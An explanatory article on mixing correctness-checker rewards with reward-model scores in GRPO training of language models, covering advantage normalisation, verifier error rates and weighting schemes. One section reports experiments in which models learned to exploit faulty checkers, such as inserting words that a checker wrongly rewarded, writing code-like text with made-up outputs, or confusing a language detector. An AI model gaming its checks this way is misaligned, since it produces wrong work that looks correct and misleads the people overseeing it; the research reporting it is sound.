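# Combining correctness rewards with reward-model scores in language-model reinforcement learning

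## Correctness checks, reward models and how their scores become updates

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers a prompt, a scoring rule gives the answer a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely. Developers usually apply reinforcement learning last, after the model has learned to predict text and imitate worked examples.

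*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes two main sources of reward. When quality is a matter of judgement, as in conversation, developers train a reward model, a second network that gives a whole answer one real-valued quality score. When a task has a right answer, as in mathematics and programming, they can use a verifier, which is a program or model that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

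Some training designs use both a verifier and a reward model on the same task. The verifier rewards correct answers, and the reward model can distinguish between answers that the verifier scores the same. But the two scores mean different things, and adding them together can give bad results. The reasons lie in where each score comes from and how the training algorithm uses it.

### What a verifier computes

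The mathematics checker described in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) parses the model's solution into a structured form, such as a number or a symbolic expression, simplifies it, and uses computer algebra to compare it with the reference answer. The reward is 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise, so an answer of 2/4 should pass when the reference is 0.5. For code, the check can be a unit test, a short program that runs the model's code and compares its output with the expected output.

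*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a very simple rule. An answer earns 1 if it contains the correct final result, as checked by the open-source tool Math-Verify, and 0 otherwise.

Such a rule scores only the final result. It gives 1 to a solution that reaches the right number through a false step, and it gives a careful solution with a slip in its last line the same 0 as nonsense. Verifiers also make mistakes, mostly by rejecting correct answers in an unusual format.

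The advantage of correctness checks is their stability. A reward model is accurate only for answers that resemble its training data, and reinforcement learning steadily moves the language model's answers away from that data. Developers who train with a reward model therefore usually add a KL penalty, which keeps the language model close to its starting point. A fixed rule has no training data to drift away from, and Liu and colleagues drop the penalty.

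### How a reward model learns its scores

A reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y). It learns from annotators' comparisons of answers rather than from target scores. In the procedure Wang and colleagues describe, annotators rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and developers break each ranking into pairs, so nine answers yield 36 pairs. Tao and colleagues note that most reward models for mathematical reasoning learn from problems whose answers a program can check, so the labels need not depend on personal preference.

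The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the comparisons to the scores. Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other. The model sets the probability of that preference to

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training minimises the average, over all pairs, of the loss

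$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

As a running example, suppose a language model answers one math problem four times. Answers A and B are correct and C and D are wrong, so the verifier returns 1, 1, 0 and 0. A reward model scores the same answers 4, 1, 7 and 0, so the highest score goes to C, a wrong answer.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the three-point gap between C and A implies a 95% chance that an annotator would pick C. If the training data contained this pair, the loss on it would be 0.05 if C were labeled the preferred answer and 3.05 if A were.

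Now add 100 to every score, giving 104, 101, 107 and 100. All the gaps stay the same, so all the probabilities and losses stay the same too. The same holds if we add an amount f(x) that depends on the prompt, because it cancels:

$$[r(x,y_w) + f(x)] - [r(x,y_l) + f(x)] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

Training on pairs from a single prompt therefore constrains only the differences between answers to that prompt. Zero has no meaning on this scale, so D's score of 0 does not mark it as worthless and is unrelated to the 0 that the verifier returned. The offset can also differ between prompts, so an answer that scores 4 on one problem may be worse than an answer that scores 1 on another. The data do not determine the scores without an added constraint, such as the requirement in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) that the scores of all items sum to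 zero.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses that a reward-model score is not a probability of correctness. Getting a probability requires fitting a separate calibration step. When Tao and colleagues used a mathematics reward model to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, they had to choose the threshold themselves, and tried 1, 3, 5 and 7.

Developers could collect comparisons between answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that nothing in the theory limits comparisons to answers to the same prompt, and argues that comparisons across prompts can improve the annotations. Enough of them would fix the offsets of different prompts relative to one another, leaving one constant undetermined for the whole model. Developers also often centre the scores by subtracting a running mean, one of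 the remedies in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). This fixes the average score, but a single running mean cannot remove an offset that varies by prompt.

The size of the gap between two reward-model scores is only partly informative. A gap of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1 that annotators prefer the higher-scoring answer, but that answer may be only slightly better. The spread of the scores also depends partly on when the developers stopped training, because once a reward model orders every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss further.

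*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists two reward-model weaknesses that would explain how a wrong answer like C gets the highest score: longer answers tend to score higher, and a single number has to represent every quality at once. A long, well-presented solution with the wrong result could therefore easily score highest.

### Two meanings of "dense"

Papers on this subject often call the reward model's score a "dense" reward and the verifier's a "sparse" one. "Dense" has two senses, and confusing them causes problems.

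Tao and colleagues use "dense" to mean that a score is graded. Their reward model scores each whole answer on a continuous scale, while the verifier gives one of only two values. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) uses the word for how often rewards arrive within an answer. In this sense, a single reward at the end of the answer is sparse, however finely graded it is. A process reward model, which scores single reasoning steps, gives a denser signal, and a reward on every token (one of the word fragments in which a language model writes) gives the densest.

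So the score of 7 for answer C is dense in the first sense and sparse in the second. The difference affects how training assigns credit within an answer. When the whole answer gets one score, every token shares it. For step scores, Wang and colleagues give the standard formula, in which a token's return is the sum of the scores of all steps that end at that token or later. If a solution has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, tokens in the first step have a return of 1.9, those in the second 1.0, and those in the third 0.8.

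### From rewards to advantages

During training, the language model samples several answers to each prompt. Each sampled answer is a rollout, and all the rollouts for the same prompt in one training step form a group. A, B, C and D are a group of four. Groups are often larger in practice. For example, *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) uses groups of sixteen in its main experiments.

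The algorithm does not apply the rewards directly. It first converts each one into an advantage, a number that sets how strongly the update reinforces the rollout (if positive) or discourages it (if negative). The most common recipe in this field is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For a group of G rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout i is

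$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in the rollout gets this advantage. The verifier's rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages of A, B, C and D are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

All figures for this example use the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of rollouts. Software that divides by one less than that number would give ±0.87 for the same group. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate. The convention is worth checking before comparing numbers from two codebases.

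Subtracting the mean is harmless. The update follows the average of the reward times the gradient of the answer's log-probability. If we subtract a constant b from the reward, the extra term is b times the average gradient of the log-probability, and that average is zero, because the probabilities of all possible answers always sum to 1. The subtraction changes nothing on average and reduces noise. (The group mean is not strictly a constant, since it contains the rollout's own reward, but the only effect is to shrink the expected update by a factor of (G−1)/G, or three quarters in a group of four.)

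Dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative weight of prompts, because the divisor differs between them. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. In a group of sixteen rollouts with one correct, the standard deviation is 0.24 and the correct rollout gets an advantage of 3.87. In a group with eight correct, each correct rollout gets an advantage of 1. Very hard and very easy prompts therefore gain weight relative to prompts of medium difficulty, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives a closed form for the effect. If p is the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly, the update with mean subtraction alone increases p itself. With the division, and for large groups, the update increases 2 arcsin √p, whose slope is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.99.

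Liu and colleagues therefore drop the division and keep

$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G),$$

which we can call mean-only normalisation. In the example it gives the verifier's rewards advantages of +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Their full method, Dr. GRPO, makes one more change. GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length, which softens the penalty on long wrong answers, and Dr. GRPO removes that division as well.

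There is little evidence on whether dropping the standard deviation matters in practice. When Liu and colleagues trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters both ways, Dr. GRPO kept wrong answers much shorter. But they had removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation together, and one would expect the length division to affect length. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changes the terms one at a time on grade-school mathematics, with a model of about one billion parameters and only 80 training steps. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for a single run of standard GRPO. Dr. GRPO's average lead is no larger than the difference between its two runs. Both experiments used a correctness reward, so their results may not apply to reward models, where dividing by the standard deviation also removes the arbitrary unit of the scores.

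Advantages can also be computed in two other ways. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method GRPO is based on, trains a separate value model to predict the remaining reward at each token, and measures the advantage against that prediction instead of against a group. Batch-level normalisation computes its statistics over all the rollouts in a training batch, across prompts, so a prompt whose rewards hardly vary gets no extra weight.

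### When every answer gets the same mark

Suppose all four answers had been correct. Every reward would be 1, so the mean would be 1 and each reward minus the mean would be zero. The difference is also zero when all four answers are wrong. We can call either kind of group uniform. The standard deviation of a uniform group is zero too, so implementations add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing zero by zero, and every advantage is zero. Because the update is the sum of advantages times gradients, the group contributes nothing to it, apart from any KL penalty. Mean-only normalisation also gives zero advantages, because the numerator is already zero.

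Uniform groups are common. If each rollout is correct with probability p, independently of the others, Mahrooghi and colleagues give the chance of a uniform group as

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

If a model gets a prompt right half the time, a group of four answers has a one in eight chance of being uniform, meaning all correct or all wrong. If it gets the prompt right 90% of the time, the chance is 66% with four answers and 19% with sixteen. At 99% accuracy, even groups of sixteen are uniform 85% of the time. Generating these uniform groups uses compute but provides no training signal.

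Groups in which almost all responses receive the same reward also contribute little on average. Mahrooghi and colleagues show that the expected GRPO gradient for a prompt contains a factor of √(p(1−p)), where p is the probability of a correct response. This factor vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1. Under mean-only normalisation the corresponding factor is p(1−p), which vanishes faster. The difficulty bias is therefore relative, in that GRPO gives very easy and very hard prompts more weight than the mean-only variant does.

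A reward model will rarely give four different answers exactly the same score, so uniform groups are one obvious place to use it. However, the mixed group in the example gives some reason to doubt that its scores are a good guide there.

### The example under each reward alone

The reward model's scores of 4, 1, 7 and 0 have a mean of 3, so their deviations from the mean are 1, −2, 4 and −3. The average squared deviation is 7.5, which makes the standard deviation 2.74. GRPO divides each deviation by the standard deviation to get the advantages in the table.

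| Rollout | Verifier result | Reward-model score | GRPO advantage, verifier only | GRPO advantage, reward model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | +1 | 0.37 |
| B | 1 | 1 | +1 | −0.73 |
| C | 0 | 7 | −1 | 1.46 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.10 |

The lack of a fixed zero doesn't affect the last column, which would stay the same if every score were increased by 100 or multiplied by ten. Mean-only normalisation would give advantages of 1, −2, 4 and −3. It removes the offset but keeps the scores' unit, and C's advantage is eight times the largest advantage from the verifier's rewards under the same rule.

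The reward model ranks C, a wrong answer, above A and B, which are both correct. An update based only on its scores would reinforce C about four times as strongly as A and would discourage B. An update based only on the verifier's results would push all four answers in the right direction, but it would reinforce A and B equally, regardless of any difference in quality reflected in their reward-model scores of 4 and 1.

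## Deciding whether a reward model adds anything to the checker

A reward model takes extra compute on every rollout and, as answer C showed, can push training in the wrong direction. It can help when the verifier misjudges an answer, because a second score could correct the error. It can also help when the verifier is right but gives every answer in the group the same mark, because only a second score can then tell them apart. Developers can measure how common both situations are before training, using a few hundred rollouts from the model they plan to train.

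### How often the verifier is wrong

To test a verifier, people read a sample of rollouts, decide which are correct, and compare their labels with the verifier's verdicts. Recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

Tao and colleagues report these rates for a deliberately difficult set of 250 math problems. Half are competition questions whose complicated answer formats tend to make a checker reject correct answers, and the other half are problems a small language model almost never solves. Three language models answered each problem, giving 750 answers.

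| Checker | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: math_reward | 10.1% | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| Rules: Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 96.1% | 1.6% |
| Rules: math_verify (verl version) | 68.4% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Language model trained as a verifier | 49.5% | 89.3% | 6.3% |
| Reward model AceMath-7B-RM, score at least 1 | 91.7% | 67.7% | 46.4% |
| The same, score at least 3 | 84.2% | 72.7% | 33.5% |
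| The same, score at least 5 | 73.8% | 76.6% | 23.9% |
| The same, score at least 7 | 62.4% | 78.5% | 18.1% |

The rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but even the best of them rejects nearly a third of the correct ones. At a threshold of 1, the reward model rejects few correct answers but accepts almost half of the wrong ones. The published rates imply that about 387 of the 750 answers were correct, so replacing the best rules with the reward model at that threshold would recover about 90 correct answers and accept about 168 wrong ones. Raising the threshold to 7 makes the reward model accept fewer correct answers than the best rules do, and it still accepts 18.1% of the wrong ones.

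This test is slightly unfair to a reward model because it applies one threshold to every problem. The scores' offset can vary between prompts, so the model may rank answers to a single problem better than these figures suggest.

The choice of rule-based checker made a very large difference and requires almost no extra resources. Simple rules also make mistakes on more ordinary problems. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) compared several checkers with human labels on 5,556 answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Exact text matching agreed with the human labels 75.9% of the time, and matching after tidying up spaces and LaTeX commands agreed 89.5% of the time. The sample deliberately included cases where the checkers disagreed, so these rates are not typical, but they show how much a small change to the rules can improve accuracy.

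A hand-checked sample should cover many prompts, with only one or two rollouts from each. Xin estimates a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors on answers to the same prompt. At that correlation, eight answers to one prompt provide about as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent answers. The estimate is based on the checkers' verdicts rather than the human labels, and Xin notes that some of the correlation may reflect how hard each prompt is.

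### How many groups are uniform

Xin also counted uniform groups. Among 24,998 groups of eight answers, between 65% and 67% were uniform, depending on the checker.

Putting the model's average accuracy of roughly 26% into the earlier formula for uniform groups would have given an estimate of about 9% or 10%. The formula holds for a single prompt, but prompts differ in difficulty. If a model always solved 26% of the prompts and never solved the others, its average would also be 26%, but every group would be uniform. Developers should therefore count uniform groups in real rollouts instead of calculating them from an average.

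Practitioners should also read some of the groups in which the verifier marks every answer wrong. Suppose two of the four answers in a group are correct. A verifier with 68.4% recall and independent errors would reject both about 10% of the time, and one with 10.1% recall would do so 81% of the time. The risk is higher if both answers use a format that the verifier can't parse. If an all-wrong group contains correct answers, the verifier needs to be improved. If it contains none, the prompt is too hard for the model at present, and a reward model could at least distinguish a near miss from nonsense.

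### How well the reward model ranks answers

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The running example has four pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. A and B both outscore D, but C outscores both A and B, so the reward model's AUROC on this group is 2/4, or 0.5.

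Developers should compute AUROC separately for each group, since GRPO compares answers only within a group. Tao and colleagues did this for the mixed groups from one training step, using the verifier's verdicts as the labels. The mean AUROC was 0.79 and the median was 0.92. It was at least 0.9 in 56.8% of the groups, but between 0.4 and 0.6, close to chance, in 13.7%.

Tao and colleagues conclude that the reward model gives reliable ranking signals in most cases. But a high AUROC against verifier labels shows only that the reward model agrees with the verifier. A reward model that copied the verifier's labels would have an AUROC of 1 but add no information.

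The measure can even mark a reward model down for ranking answers correctly. Suppose a person reads answer C and finds that it is correct, and that the verifier rejected it because of its format. The correct answers are now A, B and C, which all outscore D, so the AUROC against the truth is 1. The same scores looked useless against the verifier's labels because the verifier had mislabelled C.

To find out whether the reward model adds information, developers need to test it within each verifier class, against human judgement:

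- Among the answers that the verifier rejected, does the reward model score the wrongly rejected ones above those that really are wrong?
- Among the answers that the verifier accepted, how often does the reward model agree with people about which of two solutions is better?

In the example, the second test is whether A really is a better solution than B. This should matter less to a developer who only wants more correct answers than to one who also wants clear reasoning. Ranking A above B raises accuracy only if learning what makes A better also helps the model solve other problems.

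AUROC cannot replace these tests because it requires both correct and incorrect answers. It cannot be computed within a uniform group, where the verifier gives every answer the same label, and the reward model would have the most influence in those groups.

A good result also holds only for a limited time because, as Pan and colleagues point out, the reward model has to extrapolate as the language model's answers drift. Developers should therefore repeat the tests on fresh rollouts during training.

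### Two experiments in which the reward model did not help

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained the small language model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with PPO. One run used only a correctness reward. Another added the score of an outcome reward model, which estimates from a solution's text whether its final answer is correct. The correctness reward had a weight of 5 and the learned score a weight of 1.

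Adding the reward model's score to the correctness reward made almost no difference. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 24.90% before training to 30.58% with the correctness reward alone and 30.57% with both. When the model sampled its answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely next token, accuracy was 27.05% with the correctness reward alone and 27.12% with both.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the outcome reward model had no information to add. This seems right to me, but it is specific to their setup. They trained the reward model on correctness labels, so it was estimating something the verifier already determined.

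*Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training language models after pre-training, includes a similar test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A correct answer earned 10 points, and in some runs the developers added a reward model's score. They compared the two approaches at six strengths of the KL penalty. The correctness reward did better alone, and adding the scores made the results noisier, especially the average across other benchmarks. The developers advise against using the reward model's scores. They plot the results but don't tabulate them, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

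### Why the results might differ

Tao and colleagues, by contrast, report gains from combining the two signals. In the method they used, the reward model can only reorder answers that the verifier puts in the same class. Several differences between the experiments could explain the difference in results.

One possible explanation is how often the checker was wrong. Answers to GSM8K problems are plain numbers, so an exact match should rarely reject a correct one, leaving a reward model few mistakes to fix. This can't be the whole explanation, since Tao and colleagues also found gains on problems they had selected because a sampled solution passed the checker. Wrongful rejections should be uncommon on those problems.

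Uniform groups are a likelier source of those gains. Tao and colleagues used GRPO, which learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward. Gao and colleagues and *Tulu 3* both used PPO, which compares each reward with a value model's prediction. If the value model predicts a 70% chance of success and all eight answers are correct, they all still get a positive advantage. A reward model therefore has less to add under PPO.

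The reward models also differed in their training. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on correctness labels for sampled solutions, so it had little chance to learn anything beyond what the verifier checks. *Tulu 3* describes training its general reward model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of broad preferences about chatbot answers, which may have little to do with good arithmetic. Tao and colleagues used a specialist mathematics reward model with 7 billion parameters to train a 4-billion-parameter language model, so the reward model could plausibly recognise good partial work that the smaller model could not yet complete.

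None of these papers changes the three factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each one matters.

### What verifier errors do to training

If the main problem is a faulty verifier, developers should ask how much harm its errors do before adding a reward model. Random errors seem to do little. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems and, with a fixed probability, reversed all the test results for a group. At error rates up to 20%, the average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the score from training with accurate tests, and at 30% it was 2 points lower. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, though. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

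The running example shows why training can still work despite this. Reversing the verdicts changes the advantages from +1, +1, −1 and −1 to −1, −1, +1 and +1. If this happens 20% of the time, A's average advantage is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, so the update is weaker but still in the right direction on average. Errors in the verdicts on individual answers can scramble the order within a group, and they seem to do more harm. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 when Plesner and colleagues reversed results for single rollouts and 0.891 when they reversed whole groups, although the 0.864 comes from only two runs.

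Real verifiers make systematic errors, which a language model can learn to avoid or exploit. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) adds such errors to an otherwise perfect checker for decimal arithmetic.

Rejecting correct answers mostly slowed training. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common LaTeX format, the models learned to use another format and eventually did about as well as models trained with a perfect checker. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only caused a longer delay. One model switched to Chinese, and the other learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

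Wrongful acceptances did much more harm. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, the false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 and accuracy stalled. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy also levelled off too low. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the model began writing code-like text with made-up outputs, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

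The checker's initial error rate did not predict the final result. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, allowing only those on one side of the true answer. This lowered the initial false positive rate but made the final result worse, probably because it taught the model to give answers that were consistently too high or too low.

These experiments use artificial errors on a simple task, but they weaken the case for using a reward model to rescue rejected answers. On Tao and colleagues' hard problems, doing so would replace wrongful rejections, which a model can often learn to work around, with wrongful acceptances it can learn to exploit. But if the verifier rejects every answer to some type of problem, whatever its format, the model gets no signal there and cannot work around the error.

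### Improving the verifier instead

Improving the verifier may take less work than adding a reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, recommends making a task checkable by a program wherever possible, because a program's verdict is fast, repeatable and takes almost no compute. When rules can't handle the answer format, developers can use a language model to judge whether an answer matches the reference. This still gives a reward of 1 or 0, so it avoids the problem of scale, but it doesn't help with groups whose answers really are all correct or all wrong.

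Tao and colleagues compared several of these options using Qwen3-4B-Base. After a short round of supervised training, they trained the model on two sets of 2,000 problems. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks with easily checked answers.

| Source of reward | Trained on easy-to-verify problems | Trained on hard-to-verify problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before reinforcement learning) | 48.2% | 48.2% |
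| Rule-based verifier | 58.3% | 47.4% |
| Small language model trained as a verifier | 58.6% | 53.8% |
| General 7-billion-parameter model prompted to verify | 58.1% | 55.6% |
| Reward model alone | 56.4% | 55.1% |

On the easy-to-verify problems, the rules did about as well as either language model. On the hard-to-verify problems, training with the rules produced no improvement, while prompting a general model to check the answers raised accuracy by 8.2 points over the rules. Tao and colleagues' combined method gained 9.4 points, so a better verifier provided most of the benefit. However, the hard set consists of problems whose sampled solutions failed the checker. Some of those solutions may have been wrong, so the set may include problems that are hard to solve rather than hard to check.

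Training with a language-model verifier can give worse results than training with real tests. Plesner and colleagues replaced their programming tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. These were single runs, so they don't establish that low precision caused the decline, but they are a good reason to check a judge's false positives as well as its recall.

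It makes sense to fix the verifier before deciding on a reward model, because the fix changes the other measurements. Some groups of answers that the verifier had marked all wrong will become mixed, and its labels will be a better test of the reward model's ranking. If many groups are still uniform after the fix, and the reward model's scores match people's judgments of the answers within them, the reward model can add information that the verifier doesn't provide.

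## Putting both rewards on one scale before adding them

The simplest way to use both signals is to add them. If v is the verifier's result, s is the reward model's score and λ is a weight chosen by the developer, each rollout's reward is

$$r = v + \lambda s,$$

and GRPO turns these rewards into advantages as usual.

With λ = 1, the rewards for A, B, C and D are 5, 2, 7 and 0, and the advantages are 0.56, −0.56, 1.30 and −1.30. The update reinforces C, which is wrong, more than any other answer, and discourages B, which is correct.

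A smaller λ fixes this. Every correct answer outranks every wrong one if B, the lower-scoring correct answer, gets a higher total reward than C. That requires 1 + λ > 7λ, so λ must be below 1/6. But this ranking doesn't guarantee that the update pushes each answer in the right direction. When λ is between 1/8 and 1/6, C ranks below A and B but is still above the group mean, so GRPO reinforces it. With λ = 0.1, the advantages are 1.14, 0.57, −0.19 and −1.53, so GRPO reinforces both correct answers, A more than B, and discourages both wrong ones.

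### How much of the reward comes from the reward model

The value of λ says little by itself about how much the reward model counts. Within a group, let σ_v and σ_s be the standard deviations of the verifier's results and the reward model's scores. The variance of the combined reward is

$$\sigma_r^2 = \sigma_v^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_s^2 + 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(v,s).$$

The last term belongs to both signals. If we give half of it to each, the reward model's share of the variance is

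$$\text{share} = \frac{\lambda^2\sigma_s^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(v,s)}{\sigma_r^2}.$$

In the example, σ_v² is 0.25, σ_s² is 7.5 and the covariance is −0.25. At λ = 1 the combined variance is 7.25, and the reward model contributes all of it, so the verifier has no net influence. This can be seen in the advantages, which average zero for the two correct answers and also for the two wrong ones.

The same algebra shows what λ does to each advantage. If A^v and A^s are the advantages a rollout would get from the verifier alone and from the reward model alone, its advantage under the sum is

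$$A = \frac{\sigma_v}{\sigma_r}A^{v} + \frac{\lambda\sigma_s}{\sigma_r}A^{s}.$$

The reward model's weight relative to the verifier's is therefore λσ_s/σ_v. In the example, λ = 1 gives a relative weight of 5.5, and λ = 0.1 gives 0.55.

The standard deviations of the verifier's rewards and the reward model's scores both vary between groups. The verifier's standard deviation, σ_v, peaks at 0.5 when half the answers are correct and falls to 0.24 when only one in sixteen is correct. A fixed λ therefore gives the reward model about twice as much relative weight in a group with one correct answer in sixteen as in a group with half correct, even if its scores are equally spread in both. If the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, σ_v is zero and the advantage depends only on the reward model's scores. GRPO then cancels λ when it divides by the group's standard deviation, so a λ of 0.001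 has nearly the same effect as a λ of 1.

### Why a weight tuned at the start can fail later

The language model's answers change during training, and the scores change with them, so a λ chosen to suit σ_s at the start of training may not suit it later.

Suppose that later in training four answers like A, B, C and D score 22, 13, 31 and 10. Each score is three times the old one plus 10. The added 10 has no effect, but tripling the spread lowers the limit on λ that keeps correct answers ranked above incorrect ones from 1/6 to 1/18. With λ = 0.1, the advantages are now 0.91, −0.11, 0.80 and −1.59, so the update discourages B again and reinforces C almost as much as A.

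Reward-model scores can shift a lot during training. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-verify problems with the reward model alone, its mean score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, and later passed 40. Including a verifier in the reward would probably have slowed the rise. They report only the mean, but the spread of the scores is unlikely to stay the same when the scores move that far.

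The spread could also shrink, for example if the model's answers to a prompt become more alike. Then the reward model would gradually stop mattering in mixed groups.

### A test of weighted sums

Tao and colleagues tried three weighted sums, using the same language model and easy-to-verify training problems as in their other designs. The first column of results gives the average accuracy on four benchmarks with easily checked answers. The second gives the accuracy on the 250 difficult problems they also used to test verifiers.

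| Reward | Easy-to-verify | Hard-to-verify |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Reward model alone | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Sum, verifier's weight 0.1 | 57.6% | 60.2% |
| Sum, verifier's weight 0.5 | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Sum, verifier's weight 0.9 | 55.9% | 60.4% |

The summed rewards performed about as well as the verifier alone. With one answer to each of 250 problems, the sampling error in the last column is about 3 percentage points, so the differences there between the sums and the verifier are too small to be meaningful. Tao and colleagues write that naive mixing destabilises training, but these figures show a lack of benefit more clearly than they show harm.

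They don't mention rescaling the scores before mixing them in this test. If the two weights added up to 1, as is usual, the three values of λ were 9, 1 and 0.11. On raw scores spread like those in the example, only λ = 0.11 would keep correct answers ranked above incorrect ones. That sum should have been the most similar to the verifier alone, but it did worst on the easy-to-verify benchmarks, 2.4 points below the verifier. Chance differences between training runs may be about that large.

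So the test is evidence against adding raw scores with a guessed weight, but it didn't measure how a sum would do if the developers had first put the scores on a suitable scale. Tao and colleagues got much better results, 62.0% and 73.2%, by giving correct and incorrect answers separate ranges, though that design also changed how much each prompt counted.

### Standardising the scores

Standardisation replaces each score with its distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations:

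$$z = \frac{s - m}{S}, \qquad r = v + \mu z.$$

Here m and S are a mean and a standard deviation, and μ is the new weight. The developer has to standardise the scores before adding them. GRPO later standardises the sum, but dividing the sum by a constant doesn't change the proportions of the two signals in it.

If m and S are computed from the rollout's own group, the reward model's relative weight becomes μ/σ_v, which no longer depends on the spread of its scores. The standardised scores in the example are 0.37, −0.73, 1.46 and −1.10. A weight of μ = 1 is still too large, because it gives C, an incorrect rollout, the highest reward. With μ = 0.25 the rewards are 1.09, 0.82, 0.37 and −0.27, so both correct rollouts rank above both incorrect ones.

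A developer can also pick a weight μ that keeps correct responses ranked above incorrect ones in every group. Two standardised scores in a group of N can differ by at most √(2N), which happens when the two lie equally far on either side of the mean and all the others equal the mean. Any μ below 1/√(2N) therefore preserves this ranking. The limit is 0.35 for groups of four, 0.25 for eight and 0.18 for sixteen. These limits are for the worst case, and weights up to 0.46 preserve the ranking in the example group.

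The weakness of group standardisation is that it stretches small differences. Scores of 4.04, 4.01, 4.07 and 4.00 standardise to exactly the same values as 4, 1, 7 and 0. If the reward model gives four answers nearly equal scores, the small differences are probably noise, but this method gives them as much weight as large ones.

Running standardisation avoids that by computing S from many recent groups, so small score differences within a group stay small. If the running standard deviation is 3 and μ is 0.25, the example's effective λ is 0.083, which is low enough to preserve correctness order. But a group whose scores are unusually spread out can still break that order, and the running statistics take time to adjust after a sudden change.

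A running standard deviation computed over all recent reward-model scores includes differences in average score between prompts. This makes it too large, so dividing by it gives the reward model less weight than the developer intended. Averaging the standard deviations within each prompt's group of responses avoids this.

Batch standardisation has the same flaw. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses it on a single reward, so mixing isn't an issue, and sets every value to zero when all the rewards in a batch are equal.

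A developer could standardise the verifier's results as well, which leads to the design that adds separate advantages, covered later.

### The sigmoid in Qwen2.5-Math

Another remedy is to squeeze the scores into a fixed range. In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe how Alibaba's Qwen team trained a family of mathematics models with the reward

$$r = \sigma(\alpha s) + (v - 1), \qquad \alpha = 0.5,$$

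where σ is the same sigmoid function as in the Bradley–Terry model. They used this value of α in all their experiments and then applied GRPO, including the division by the standard deviation.

The sigmoid always lies between 0 and 1, so correct answers get rewards between 0 and 1 and wrong answers get rewards between −1 and 0. Every correct answer therefore gets a higher reward than every wrong one, whatever the reward model's scores are. In the example, the rewards are 0.88, 0.62, −0.03 and −0.50.

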